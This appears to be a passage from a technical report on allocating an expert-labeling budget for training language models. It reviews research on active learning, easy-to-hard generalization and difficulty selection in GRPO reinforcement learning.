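The lab can score a model's uncertainty by the probability of its top answer, the gap between its top two answers, or the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. These scores can rank items differently. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for one patient, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another, the first prediction is more uncertain by the gap, but the second is more uncertain by the other two scores. For long written answers, a lab might instead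 measure how much sampled answers disagree, but this misses mistakes the model makes consistently.

Even a good score can select items that aren't worth labeling, including outliers such as a garbled case history or a disease that no user will ask about. The model is uncertain about these outliers, but learning their answers doesn't help it with other questions. TypiClust avoids this problem by favoring typical items, but it misses useful rare cases when the budget is large.

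Other items are ambiguous. If physicians split evenly between two diagnoses, a well-trained model should give each about 50%, and more labels won't make it more certain. A lab that uses uncertainty sampling can keep buying labels for such items indefinitely. One remedy is to train several models and look for items on which their predictions differ. If one model gives a diagnosis 95% and another gives it 5%, a label can show which is right. If both give it 50%, the models are uncertain but their predictions match, and the lab should label other items instead.

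When a lab selects hard examples from data it has already labeled, it can also select many wrong labels. A model that has learned the right answer has a high loss on a wrong label, so the mislabeled item looks hard. If 5% of labels are wrong and all of them are in the hardest fifth of the dataset, a lab that keeps only that fifth will have a training set with a quarter of its labels wrong.

Items that confuse a model may also take experts longer to label. An uncertainty score doesn't account for that time, so a lab that uses one to choose items can end up with a few very expensive labels.

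### Dividing expected value by cost

Cost-sensitive active learning ranks items by expected improvement divided by price. This applies the equal-marginal-value rule to single items, but it works only if the numerator measures improvement. Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, varies too little to offset large price differences. For a question with four possible answers, the maximum entropy is 1.39. If the model gives one answer 95% and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 0.25, less than six times lower. In the earlier illustrative prices, a hard label costs $1,330 and an easy one $7.70, a ratio of about 173. A lab that divided entropy by price would therefore rank almost every easy item above every hard one, regardless of how much the hard labels would improve the model.

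The lab needs a score in the same units as its goal, such as the expected fall in error across all users' questions. It could use earlier purchases to estimate this score for each group of similar items, then use uncertainty only to choose among similarly priced items within a group.

*BAOD* (Pardo, Xu and colleagues, 2019) takes label costs into account in a system for finding objects in photographs. For each image, the lab can buy a cheap list of the objects, buy expensive boxes showing where they are, or add boxes to a list it bought earlier. In each round, the system selects the purchases with the highest total score that fit within a spending limit. It tends to select boxes for images on which the model is uncertain and lists for the others.

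This matched the accuracy of a detector trained entirely on boxes while spending 12.8% less. With the full budget, it scored 2 points higher. It also beat plain uncertainty sampling, although that baseline was at some disadvantage because it bought lists for all the images before any boxes. Pardo and colleagues also trained a program to predict the gain in accuracy from each purchase, which is closer to the ideal numerator, but their simpler handmade score did better.

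A lab can also choose between covering more items and buying several labels for each. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice for search models, which learn from queries paired with relevant documents. When labels were expensive, covering more queries helped more than labeling more documents per query.

### Spending the budget in installments

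A lab can reduce the risk from a bad pilot by buying a few labels, fitting learning curves, and using them to decide only the next purchase. Tae and Whang's system does this for groups of data with different prices. It trains models on random subsets of the labels already bought, fits a power law for each group, and calculates how to split the budget to best reduce both the average error and the differences between groups. It then buys only some of the labels in that plan and fits the curves again.

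One test started with 200 images of each of ten kinds of clothing and bought 6,000 more. Buying them all at once according to the first set of curves reduced the loss from 0.42 to 0.33, while buying in four to nine rounds and updating the curves along the way reduced it to about 0.30. The one-time plan bought 2,203 images of one kind, while the plans with updated curves bought 1,239 to 1,495. In another test, reaching the same loss by buying equal amounts for every group cost 15% to 100% more. The method still beat equal purchases when it started from only 30 images per group and the first curves were very noisy.

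Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023), in *Full or Weak annotations?*, spent the budget in installments to choose between two kinds of label for training a model to outline objects in images. A strong label is a full outline, and a weak label only names what the image contains. They assumed a strong label costs 12 times as much as a weak one.

Their method works as follows:

1. Buy a small starting set of both kinds of label.
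2. Train models on different mixtures drawn from those labels, and record how well each one does.
3. Fit a surface that predicts performance, and the uncertainty of the prediction, for any number of strong and weak labels.
4. Find the largest improvement the remaining budget could be expected to buy.
5. Make the cheapest purchase expected to deliver a set fraction of that improvement. With four rounds left, the fraction is a quarter.
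6. Add the new labels and return to step 2.

They used eight rounds and compared the method with fixed splits that put 50% to 95% of the money into outlines. No fixed split was best for every dataset. Spending 90% on outlines worked best for scans of the retina but poorly for underwater photographs. The best split also changed with the budget. For a collection of everyday photographs, 95% was best at small budgets but fell below average once the budget passed 25,000 times the price of a weak label. A lab that tested every split on a small budget and kept the winner would therefore have used a below-average split at larger budgets.

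The adaptive method did well on three of the four datasets, though it wasn't always the best. On the underwater photographs, it started well but got worse as the budget grew. The surface in step 3 assumes that performance rises with the logarithm of the number of labels, and on this dataset it didn't. Using only three rounds also made the results much less reliable, because each decision depended on predictions far from the data. A lab should compare each round's result with the forecast, and go back to a simple split if the forecasts are repeatedly wrong.

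Buying labels in installments is harder with language models because every point on a curve requires a training run. Tae and Whang cut the number of runs in a typical case from about 500 to 50 by shrinking all the groups together instead of one at a time. The lab also needs enough test labels to detect the gains. If b is 0.5 and the error is 10%, doubling the labels lowers it to about 7%. With 500 test questions, the standard error of each measurement is more than 1 percentage point, so the lab may not be able to tell after one round which level improved most.

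A lab can test both approaches on the labels it has to decide whether its budget is still small enough to favor typical items. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes SelectAL, a procedure for doing this with images. SelectAL compares a small-budget strategy and a large-budget strategy with random choice before deciding what to label next. Its decisions stayed the same when the researchers replaced both strategies with others of the same type.

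## Whether training on easy items improves performance on hard ones

The equal-marginal-value rule assumes that labels at one difficulty level don't help at another. If they do, a lab that wants better answers to diagnostic puzzles might do best to buy answers to routine questions, which cost far less. Researchers disagree about how much training only on easy items improves performance on hard ones, an effect called easy-to-hard generalization.

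### The break-even point

Suppose one easy label improves performance on hard items as much as t hard labels would. If 1,000 easy labels raise accuracy on hard items as much as 100 hard labels do, t is 0.1. For performance on hard items, a dollar spent on easy labels is then worth t/c_easy hard labels, and a dollar spent on hard labels buys 1/c_hard of them. Easy labels are the better purchase whenever

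t > c_easy / c_hard.

If a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, t has to be above 0.5. If an easy label costs $10 and a hard one costs $160, t has to be above 0.0625. At the illustrative prices of $7.70 and $1,330, t has to be above only about 0.0058, which means an easy label needs to improve performance on hard items by only about 1/173 as much as a hard label does.

This condition can change the split completely. In the earlier $1 million training example, with easy labels at $10 and hard ones at $160, the best split put 38% of the money into hard labels. If t were 0.1, a dollar spent on easy labels would improve performance on hard items more than a dollar spent on hard labels. It would also improve performance on easy items, so the lab should buy no hard labels.

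### Why hard labels can be necessary at any price

The last conclusion holds only while t stays above the cost ratio. Easy labels may teach the model some of the skills that hard items require, such as reading a blood test, but not others, such as weighing several rare diseases against each other. Once the model has learned the shared skills, another easy label barely improves its performance on hard items, and t falls toward zero.

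In an invented example, an untrained model gets 60% of hard items wrong. Of those 60 points, 20 come from skills that easy and hard items share, 20 from skills that only hard items teach, and 20 from mistakes that no label can fix:

error on hard items = 20% + 20% × 100/(100 + n_hard + 0.1 × n_easy) + 20% × 100/(100 + n_hard)

The table uses prices of $7.70 and $1,330.

| Budget | Error with easy labels only | Error with half the money on each | Error with hard labels only |
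| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 48.7% | 51.1% | 57.2% |
| $100,000 | 41.4% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| $1 million | 40.2% | 24.5% | 24.7% |

With $10,000, easy labels are clearly the best purchase. But no number of them can bring the error below 40%, so a lab that needs 35% has to buy hard labels whatever they cost. A higher price only delays the point at which hard labels become the better use of the next dollar. Here that point comes after about 3,000 easy labels, or $23,000. If hard labels cost ten times as much, it would come after about 12,000, or $93,000.

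A lab therefore needs to know how much labels on easy items help at first and where the benefit levels off. Most experiments have measured something closer to the initial benefit.

### Evidence that easy labels do almost as well

Hase and colleagues tested models on hard questions under three conditions. The model had either no labeled examples, easy examples, or the same number of hard examples. They express the result as the Supervision Gap Recovered:

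SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions. The SGR is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they don't help at all.

The questions came from the GSM8K, ARC, StrategyQA and MMLU datasets. ARC contains school science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The researchers took high school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

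The researchers used the labels in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They also used 160 labels to train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations (a linear probe) or to fine-tune a small set of added weights (QLoRA). They stopped at 160 to keep enough hard questions for testing, since the MMLU subset had only 603 college-level questions.

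The main results, for the model Llama-2 70B with examples in the prompt, were:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples and test questions | SGR, with 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Lowest expert rating | Highest expert rating | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Simplest cognitive skills | Most complex cognitive skills | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
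| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts | 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy labels usually recover 70% to 100% of the gap. The estimates support this, but outside ARC the margins of error are very wide. The StrategyQA data are compatible with easy examples having no benefit. The percentage recovered is hard to measure when the gap is small, and on some of these datasets it was small because examples didn't help much. On the high school and college MMLU questions combined, ten random examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%.

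With QLoRA, the SGR was again between 70% and 100% on three datasets, but lower on GSM8K. On MMLU it was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so easy examples didn't become less useful as the models grew.

The SGR compares equal numbers of labels, while t compares the numbers needed for equal accuracy, so an SGR of 70% doesn't mean that t is 0.7. If 160 easy labels recover 70% of the gap but 40 hard labels would recover as much, t is only 0.25. Easy labels would then be a bad purchase at half the price of hard ones, but an excellent one at 1/173 of the price.

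Hase and colleagues tested the effect of price by training linear probes on 10 to 320 labels and assuming that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones. For the same money, probes trained on easy labels did better on hard questions more often than not. They note that the 2 to 1 ratio is close to the ratio of high school to college questions in their MMLU subset (1,143 to 603). But question counts don't measure the cost of labeling, and a physician's time could make the true cost ratio far larger. A larger ratio would favor easy labels even more, as long as adding them still improved performance.

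In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabeled some items, at twice the rate for hard items as for easy ones. On MMLU, training on easy labels gave better results on hard questions than training on hard labels once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are plausible for difficult material. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly and at most 72% of the hard graduate-level questions in GPQA. A lab whose reviewers mislabel only a few percent of hard items would have less reason to avoid them.

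Recovery also fell as the training questions got easier. On college science and mathematics questions, high school examples recovered 97% of the gap, 8th-grade examples 74%, and 3rd-grade examples 57%. The high school examples came from MMLU, like the test questions, and the others came from ARC, so the drop from 97% to 74% may partly reflect the change of dataset. The drop from 74% to 57% occurred within ARC. Even so, the 3rd-grade examples provided more than half the benefit of college examples.

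### Drawing out knowledge the model already has

Hase and colleagues think that training on a few easy examples draws out knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Ten questions about school science can't teach a model college chemistry, but on this view they can encourage it to give answers it represents as true, which works at any level of difficulty.

The examples might instead help only by showing the model how to lay out an answer. To check, the researchers wrote trivial questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA questions. In three of four comparisons, the best set of real examples gave significantly better results than the others, even though every set had the same format. They didn't run this check on GSM8K, where eight worked solutions raised overall accuracy from 5% to 56%, so format could account for more of the gain there.

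If this explanation is right, easy labels should improve performance quickly, but the gains should level off once the model is using what it learned in pretraining. Easy labels would be a cheap way to get a model to apply what it learned about common diseases, but they couldn't supply facts about a disease that barely appears in its pretraining data. A lab would need specialists to provide those facts.

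The explanation also assumes that the models hadn't seen the test questions during pretraining, which Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out. If the models had seen them, the easy examples may have helped them recall memorized answers to hard questions. Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with private questions or ones written after pretraining ended. A lab whose physicians write new case histories could do this.

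### Weaker transfer in narrower bands

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion. They used item response theory to sort six datasets into ten equal bins by how difficult the items were for models. They then fine-tuned a model on one bin and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after training. They repeated this for every bin with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

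The models improved most on the difficulty bins next to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank with distance, and in distant bins accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, for example, training on the easiest tenth helped the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with other easy questions, but its results quickly got worse from the sixth bin onward. Hard labels weren't a safe substitute for easy ones either, since on BBH, a set of mixed reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions did worse on easy ones than before training.

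Training on any bin of ARC barely changed accuracy on the other bins. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

The bins ranged from about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro to 76 in MuSR. With 76 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points, so any single result from MuSR is unreliable. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appeared across models and datasets. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of the main analysis because they had fewer than 55 questions per bin, and the models hardly learned from so few.

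Accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model, and the cause may be something other than difficulty. When the researchers first fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with MATH, accuracy dropped significantly for every model. They then replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from language models. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a model that already follows instructions well if the training text is unlike the model's own output. This alone wouldn't explain why results got worse as the difficulty gap widened, but it could explain why some gains turned into losses.

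A year earlier, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a similar experiment. It divided training items into seven difficulty bins and fine-tuned a separate model on each, plus one on a random mixture of the same size. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on competition mathematics and school word problems, the gains were largest where training and test difficulty matched. Models trained on the hardest problems did much worse than the one trained on the mixture. For a small model pretrained on chess games and tested on chess puzzles, the gains extended further across difficulty levels.

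### Training a grader on easy items

A lab can also train an automated grader on easy labels and use it to score answers to hard questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a grader might transfer to hard questions better than the model it grades. The lab would still need hard questions, but experts would not have to answer them.

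They tested this on MATH, counting levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Their graders learned from labels on easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was right, and some also judged the final answer. They used the graders in two ways:

- The model wrote many solutions to a problem, and each solution's vote for its final answer counted in proportion to the grader's score.
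- The grader supplied the reward for reinforcement learning on both easy and hard problems.

Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than the headline result suggests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with labels for easy problems only got 34.0% of all test problems right, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model trained with labels at every level. But most of the improvement was on easy problems:

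| Model with 7 billion parameters | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the easy-trained grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The test had 500 problems, a little over half of them hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% amounts to about three hard problems and could easily be due to chance.

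Grading helped more clearly in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a grader only on introductory problems. The model completely solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt each, and 10.7% when the grader chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the share rose from 0% to 3%. The extra attempts require more computing every time someone uses the model, which a lab has to weigh against the price of hard labels.

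Judging every step can also make easy items take longer to label, since marking ten steps of a routine calculation takes an expert more time than giving only the answer. The lab should include that time in c_easy before applying the break-even condition.

### Why the experiments disagree

The gap between training and test difficulty is the best-tested explanation. Most of the comparisons in Hase et al. used only easy, medium and hard groups, and recovery fell when the training questions were made much easier. Kordi et al. and Ding et al. varied the gap in smaller steps and also found that transfer weakened as it grew. A lab can therefore expect more from medium labels than from very easy ones, though it has to check whether the extra benefit justifies the price.

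Kordi and colleagues also argue that human measures of difficulty make transfer look better than it is. If some questions that people find easy are very hard for models, a training set labeled "easy" by a human measure already contains hard items. This is plausible because human and model difficulty correlate only weakly. But Kordi and colleagues didn't repeat their training with human measures, and other results suggest that the choice of measure isn't the main reason the studies disagree. Hase and colleagues also found high recovery when they sorted questions by how poorly smaller models predicted the answers. Ding and colleagues measured difficulty by human results for competition mathematics and by model results for word problems, and in both cases the gains were largest where training and test difficulty matched.

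The training method may matter too, but the evidence is indirect. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, trained models to find the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks when some can run in parallel. GRPO gave the best results on new problems in the same form as the training ones. Among the supervised methods, plain fine-tuning on the answers did worse overall than methods that trained the model on written reasoning. The training and test problems had a similar mix of difficulty, so these results don't show which method most improves performance on hard items after training on easy ones. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which may help explain their weaker results, but they didn't compare it with another method.

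Transfer may also depend on the form of the items. Lin and colleagues presented the same planning problems as ordinary text, graphs and computer code. Training on graphs or code didn't reliably improve results on ordinary text, although the same procedure solves all three. If the easy items are multiple-choice questions about blood counts and the hard ones are long case histories, the change of form may reduce transfer as much as the change in difficulty. A lab could reduce this risk by buying short, simple case histories as its easy items.

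Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose an untrained model gets 40% of hard items right, and training raises this to 44% with easy labels, 45% with hard labels, and 47% with a mixture. Easy labels then recover 80% of the gain from hard labels by Hase and colleagues' measure, add 4 points by Kordi and colleagues' measure, and fall 3 points short of the mixture by Ding and colleagues' measure. All three results are correct, but only the first makes easy labels look nearly as good as hard ones.

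The baseline also limits what a lab can infer from Kordi and colleagues. They didn't train and test any model on separate items from the same bin, so a gain of zero on hard items doesn't prove that hard labels would have done better. On ARC, where training on any bin changed little, easy and hard labels may have been equally useless. No one has published a recalculation of all the results against a common baseline.

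### Mixtures of difficulty

Several experiments favor a mixture, but they measure different things. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured consistency. They paired each easy question with a harder one that required the same steps and more, then checked how often a model that solved the harder question also solved the easy one. The most consistent model, GPT-4 Turbo, did so only 92.2% of the time on average.

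Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share of hard problems, meaning those that needed many steps. The model's consistency generally rose with that share, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems gave better results than hard problems alone. This is relevant to a lab that also wants its model to be dependable on routine questions. The consistency score doesn't measure accuracy on hard items, so the result isn't evidence about whether that accuracy improves.

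*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports an experiment with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model supervises a student model's own answers. Training on grade-school problems and training on very hard problems gave final average scores less than two points apart, and a more varied mixture generally did better than either. Because the stronger model supplied the guidance at both levels, the result is weak evidence about expert labels that become less accurate as items get harder.

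Adding hard items can also make a small model worse. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level 4 MATH problems after GRPO training on levels 1 to 3, but 12.5% after training on all five levels. By contrast, Kordi and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning experiment in which the hardest items produced the largest gains. How useful a hard item is in reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can sometimes solve it, so neither result establishes what share of labels should generally go to easy items.

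### The risks of labeling only easy items

Standard test questions may make easy-to-hard generalization look safer than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets with three problems that such questions usually lack. They tested methods that use labels only for easy items and methods that use no labels. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a linear probe to recognize true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder material.

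**Misleading features.** In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a word problem was correct. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a test on politicians' statements, nearly all the methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

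A medical model could make the same mistake if a case history mentions what the referring doctor suspects. Routine questions rarely contain such a hint, so training on them doesn't teach the model to ignore it. The lab would need expert labels for some hard cases in which the suspected diagnosis is wrong.

**Unbalanced training sets.** The second problem arises when all or nearly all the available examples are of one kind. The researchers asked models to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. No method that relied on those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe didn't use them, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. The probe reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Easy labels can therefore be better than no labels when the hard examples are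 lopsided, but a result from a large model may not hold for a small one.

**Impossible tasks.** Some items have no correct answer, or none that the model could learn or infer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to word problems with political value judgments. A good method would be confident about the solutions and uncertain about the value judgments. Every method without labels for this material was about equally confident in both, although some ranked correct solutions well above wrong ones. An expert who labels a hard case can write that the record doesn't contain enough information for a diagnosis. Training data limited to routine questions with definite answers may contain no such labels.

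Combining easy labels with methods that need no labels helped in some of these tests, but not reliably. The tests were also demanding, because the gap between comparing two numbers and detecting malicious code is much larger than the gap between a routine medical question and a diagnostic puzzle. Canavan and colleagues didn't test supervised fine-tuning, so a lab that fine-tunes on several thousand relevant easy labels might do better.

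The most serious risk is that the lab won't notice the failure. Canavan and colleagues point out that these methods are most useful where correct answers are unavailable, which is also where nobody can check whether they work. A lab that spends its whole budget on easy items can't tell whether the model is still improving on hard ones, so it should buy some labels for hard items for testing, even if it uses none for training.

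Labeling a test set of 100 hard items costs $133,000, at $1,330 each. The test measures accuracy on hard items with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, and the lab can reuse it after each new batch of easy labels. If the old and new models differ in correctness on 10 of the items, the standard error of the change is about 3 points, so a rise of 2 points could be chance. If accuracy hasn't clearly risen after several batches, the lab can train on a batch of hard labels and compare the results on the same test.

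## Which difficulty teaches most in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an expert's label is used only to score the model's own answers. If every answer to an item gets the same score, the label has no effect. The value of a label therefore depends heavily on the item's pass rate, and researchers disagree about which pass rates are best.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

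GRPO handles each item in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the item, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

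If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item in that step.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of the G answers are right, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.33 when one in eight is right. Some versions of GRPO skip the division in step 3, which squares the factor. An item with one right answer in eight then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split item instead of 66%, so these versions give less weight to hard items.

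If the pass rate is p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0% |

Using recorded pass rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts at a problem would teach the model nothing, because the attempts would all succeed or all fail. Larger groups help with hard items, but they cost more. At the $7.50 per attempt that Mechanize assumed, a group of eight costs $60. Including the money spent on groups that teach nothing, the lab would pay about $60 for each group with both successes and failures at a pass rate of 50%, $180 at 5%, and $780 at 1%.

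The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so an item with a 5% pass rate is as likely to produce a mixed group as one with a 95% pass rate. Hard items still have an advantage because training raises p. An item that starts at 5% can pass through the middle range, where nearly every group is mixed, while one that starts at 95% moves toward 100%, where few groups are. An item at exactly 0% stays there unless training on other items raises its pass rate.

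### Training on the hardest tenth

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which items a lab should choose if it can train on only a tenth of its pool. They had each model answer every item five or ten times and ranked the items by pass rate. They then trained separate copies of each model, for the same number of steps, on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth from around the median and a random tenth.

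One pool was the 7,473 school word problems in GSM8K. The other was 125 puzzles about tracking objects as they change places, so a tenth of it was about 12 puzzles. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and model | Hardest | Medium | Easiest | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 26.7 | 3.5 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 39.4 | 24.3 | 8.3 | 34.9 |
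| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 37.3 | 28.5 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 39.4 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 13.6 | −3.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 22.4 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 32.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 28.8 |

The hardest tenth gave the largest gain in every row. For the two Qwen models and Phi-4 on GSM8K, it beat the easiest tenth by 22 to 31 points but the random tenth by only 1 to 5. The GSM8K test has about 1,300 questions, so the hardest tenth's 1.1-point lead over the random tenth for Phi-4 could be due to chance.

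The researchers also measured the share of training steps in which the group was mixed. For the same three models on GSM8K, this share was 30% to 40% with the hardest items, 19% to 25% with medium ones, 18% to 22% with random ones and 4% to 8% with the easiest. Across all the models and selections, it explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains. However, random items raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points more than medium ones despite producing slightly fewer mixed groups. The random tenth contained some hard items and a wider range of difficulty, either of which could be the reason.

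Llama-3.1-8B started with much lower accuracy on GSM8K. Even its easiest tenth of the items gave mixed groups in 21% of steps, and all four selections ended within 4 points of each other. Choosing by difficulty seems to matter most when the model already solves much of the pool, because a badly chosen tenth can then contain almost nothing but items it has mastered.

In another comparison, Pikus and colleagues divided 1,000 GSM8K items at a pass rate of 25%. Three models reached accuracies of 84% to 92% when trained on the 343 to 409 items below that rate, 68% to 78% when trained on an equal number above it, and 77% to 85% when trained on all 1,000.

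These results are weaker evidence about how to spend an expert budget than the paper's title suggests. Measuring pass rates requires correct answers, so the whole pool must be labeled before the hardest tenth can be selected. Selection therefore saves training items and computing, but not labeling costs. Labeling a random tenth would cost about a tenth as much, and on GSM8K random selection lost only 1 to 5 points.

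"Hard" here also means hard for grade-school mathematics. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-8B failed all 16 attempts on only 1.63% of GSM8K problems, so the hardest tenth probably consists mostly of items that such a model can sometimes solve. Some of these items may have looked hard for superficial reasons. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it started at 61% or less on school word problems, and some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format the checker expected.

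Pikus and colleagues also tested the trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder competition problems from AIME 2025. The original model solved five of them at least once in eight attempts, and the copy trained on the medium tenth solved four. The copy trained on the hardest tenth solved six, so the reported improvement on unfamiliar problems amounts to one more problem solved.

### Results in favor of medium difficulty

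Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, selected items during training instead of beforehand. At each step, the current model answered each candidate problem 16 times. The system kept problems whose pass rate fell within a chosen range until it had 16 to train on. The table shows the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics tests.

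| Pass rates kept at each step | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8 |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1 |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9 |
| Below 60%, including 0% | 25.8 |
| Above 40%, including 100% | 23.8 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only items between 30% and 70% raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. Training on the narrowest range, 40% to 60%, beat unfiltered training in less than half as many steps, but the system had to generate and discard many more answers to fill each batch.

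The comparison between hard and medium items is less clear. The "below 60%" filter let in items with a pass rate of zero, which took up places in the batch without teaching anything, so its poor score doesn't show that hard but solvable items are worse than medium ones. The differences are also noisy, as removing only the items with a pass rate of zero lowered the score to 24.9, even though those items give no signal about correctness.

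Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They measure how far the best model that training could reach would be from the starting model on one item. Their exact formula for this distance is

log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β,

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They state that the distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at a pass rate of 50%. But at p = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact distance is 0.120 and the supposed minimum is 0.125, so the expression is an approximation and not a true lower bound. It is also a poor guide when the penalty is weak. With β at 0.1, the exact distance is 6.5 for an item at 5% and 4.3 for one at 50%. The theory therefore doesn't establish that medium items are best.

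Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, compared narrower ranges. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with groups of eight, using only items whose current number of right answers fell within a set range. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

- 64.4% with ordinary GRPO on all items
- 64.5% when they always used items with 3 to 5 right answers
- 65.2% with all items in a fixed order from easy to hard
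- 65.9% when they started with easier items and moved gradually to those with 2 to 4 right answers
- 64.1% when they continued to items with 1 to 3 right answers.

The peak at moderately hard items appeared in all three runs, but the whole range was less than 2 points. The fixed order came within half a point of the best method in two of the runs. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard training over a random order in deductive reasoning.

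A difference in method may explain why performance dropped at 1 to 3 right answers even though the hardest tenth did well. Pikus and colleagues chose items once and kept training on them as their pass rates rose. Li and colleagues stopped using an item as soon as its pass rate left the range, so their hardest range excluded items just when they had become most likely to produce mixed groups.

Two other experiments that selected items during training favored a pass rate near 50%. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), a target of 50% worked better than 30% or 70% on an arithmetic game. The 30% target brought in too many items that the model never solved. The method in *ExGRPO* (2025), which trains again on earlier successful answers, did better when it concentrated on items with pass rates near 50% rather than 25%.

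Medium items also did better in experiments with fixed sets. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,036 easy, medium or hard programming questions. Training on medium questions gave better results on both medium and hard tests, while training on hard ones progressed much more slowly.

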